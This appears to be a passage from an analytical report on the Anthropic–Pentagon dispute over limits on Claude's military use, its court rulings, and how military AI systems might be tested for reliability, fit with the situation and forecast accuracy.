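Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and did not question the military's operational expertise. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company offered to help the department move to another vendor.

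The government holds that decisions about lawful military operations belong to officials, who answer to the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the argument more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a company embedded in military systems can't also expect a "private veto over lawful operations".

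Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the DoD began designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude it from defence work. The day after Trump's order, a campaign began in which Central Command relied on Claude. On 6 March the DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

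Two courts reached different results on designations of Anthropic under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company had no back door into deployed models and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued integration a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary had not exceeded his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

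That is the latest ruling, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar decisions before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

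The courts were deciding how far the government may go in excluding a company that refuses its terms, so the rulings settle less about limits on fielded models than the dispute suggests. The California court said the department is free to choose its vendors, and even the institute that backs the government accepts that a company may decline the work.

Anthropic's two limits also raise different issues. Whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon is partly a factual question, so the department could ask for the company's evidence and have independent testers check it. If the testers agreed with Anthropic, the limit would belong in the assurance case whatever the contract allowed. Law and politics, not tests, have to settle how much surveillance a democracy should permit, although a company may still decline to take part.

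The California court found that both limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. But a vendor shapes each new version before delivery, so the government has reason to test updates from any supplier. The Pentagon can also disrupt units by withdrawing a model, as its removal order shows.

Either way, the operator bears much of the risk. She may lose a tool whose weaknesses she has learned and receive one that nobody has tested on her tasks, perhaps after her own skills have faded. Whoever wins in court, contracts could reduce this risk by letting units keep the tested version until testers have approved a replacement.

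### Reliability or fit

The loop described so far assumes that someone can eventually tell whether an output was right. In a commentary published by the US Army War College in August 2026, C. Anthony Pfaff argues that this assumption is too narrow for AI that shapes how a staff thinks. He distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle. What an enemy commander intends may remain debatable even afterwards, and so may which plan was best, because a plan's outcome depends partly on luck.

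Pfaff also argues that a staff's thinking takes place across people, software, maps and procedures. When a platform such as NGC2 sorts the data and suggests explanations, it changes what the staff notices and which questions it asks. Testing the model alone would miss this. He would judge the whole arrangement by its "fit" with the situation, in three respects:

- representation, or whether it presents the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly without overloading people;
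- inference, or whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations suited to the context;
- adaptation, or whether feedback leads them to revise their picture in time.

Commanders and staffs would assess these repeatedly and watch for signs that their understanding was diverging from events. Repeated assessment suits the maintenance loop better than a single approval does. It also directs attention to the staff's shared understanding, which is the right focus in the Minab case. By the Bloomberg account, every part of the software may have worked as designed while the staff as a whole believed something false about a building.

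However, the identity of the building at Minab was a puzzle with an available answer. Anyone with a web browser could have found out that it was a school. A reliability test would have caught the problem if it had covered the whole chain, from the age of the database to the final approval, and measured how often listed targets were really military. The case supports Pfaff's view that testers should examine more than the model, but not the idea that reliability is the wrong standard.

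He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Better software makes the team worse only when the decline in checking outweighs the drop in errors. If a system is wrong 5 times in 100 and staff catch 80 per cent of its errors, one gets through. If a better version is wrong twice in 100 but staff catch only 20 per cent, 1.6 get through. If it is wrong once in 100, at most one gets through, even if nobody checks. Speed can still raise the total number of mistakes, because staff who approve ten times as many targets at the same error rate make ten times as many.

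Fit is also hard to measure. Pfaff sets no thresholds and reports no trial, and he relies on commanders and staffs to judge whether their understanding still matches events. If the software has narrowed what they notice, it may also have made them worse at judging fit. A contractor could also exaggerate fit more easily than it could misreport an error rate.

Some of the mysteries are more testable than he suggests. A staff can attach probabilities to its forecasts, such as a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will attack within two days, and score them later. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. If seven of ten forecast events happen, a staff that gave each a 90 per cent chance scores 0.25, and one that gave each a 70 per cent chance scores 0.21. If a new model makes forecasts more confident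 but no more accurate, the score will get worse.

Plans are harder to score because nobody sees what an alternative would have achieved, but an exercise can still test how well staffs adapt. Organisers could give several staffs the same scenario, some with the AI and some without, and halfway through add a report that contradicts the original information, such as signs that a building listed as a barracks is now a clinic. They would record how many staffs noticed, how long each took to change its plan, and whether the AI helped or kept repeating the old description.
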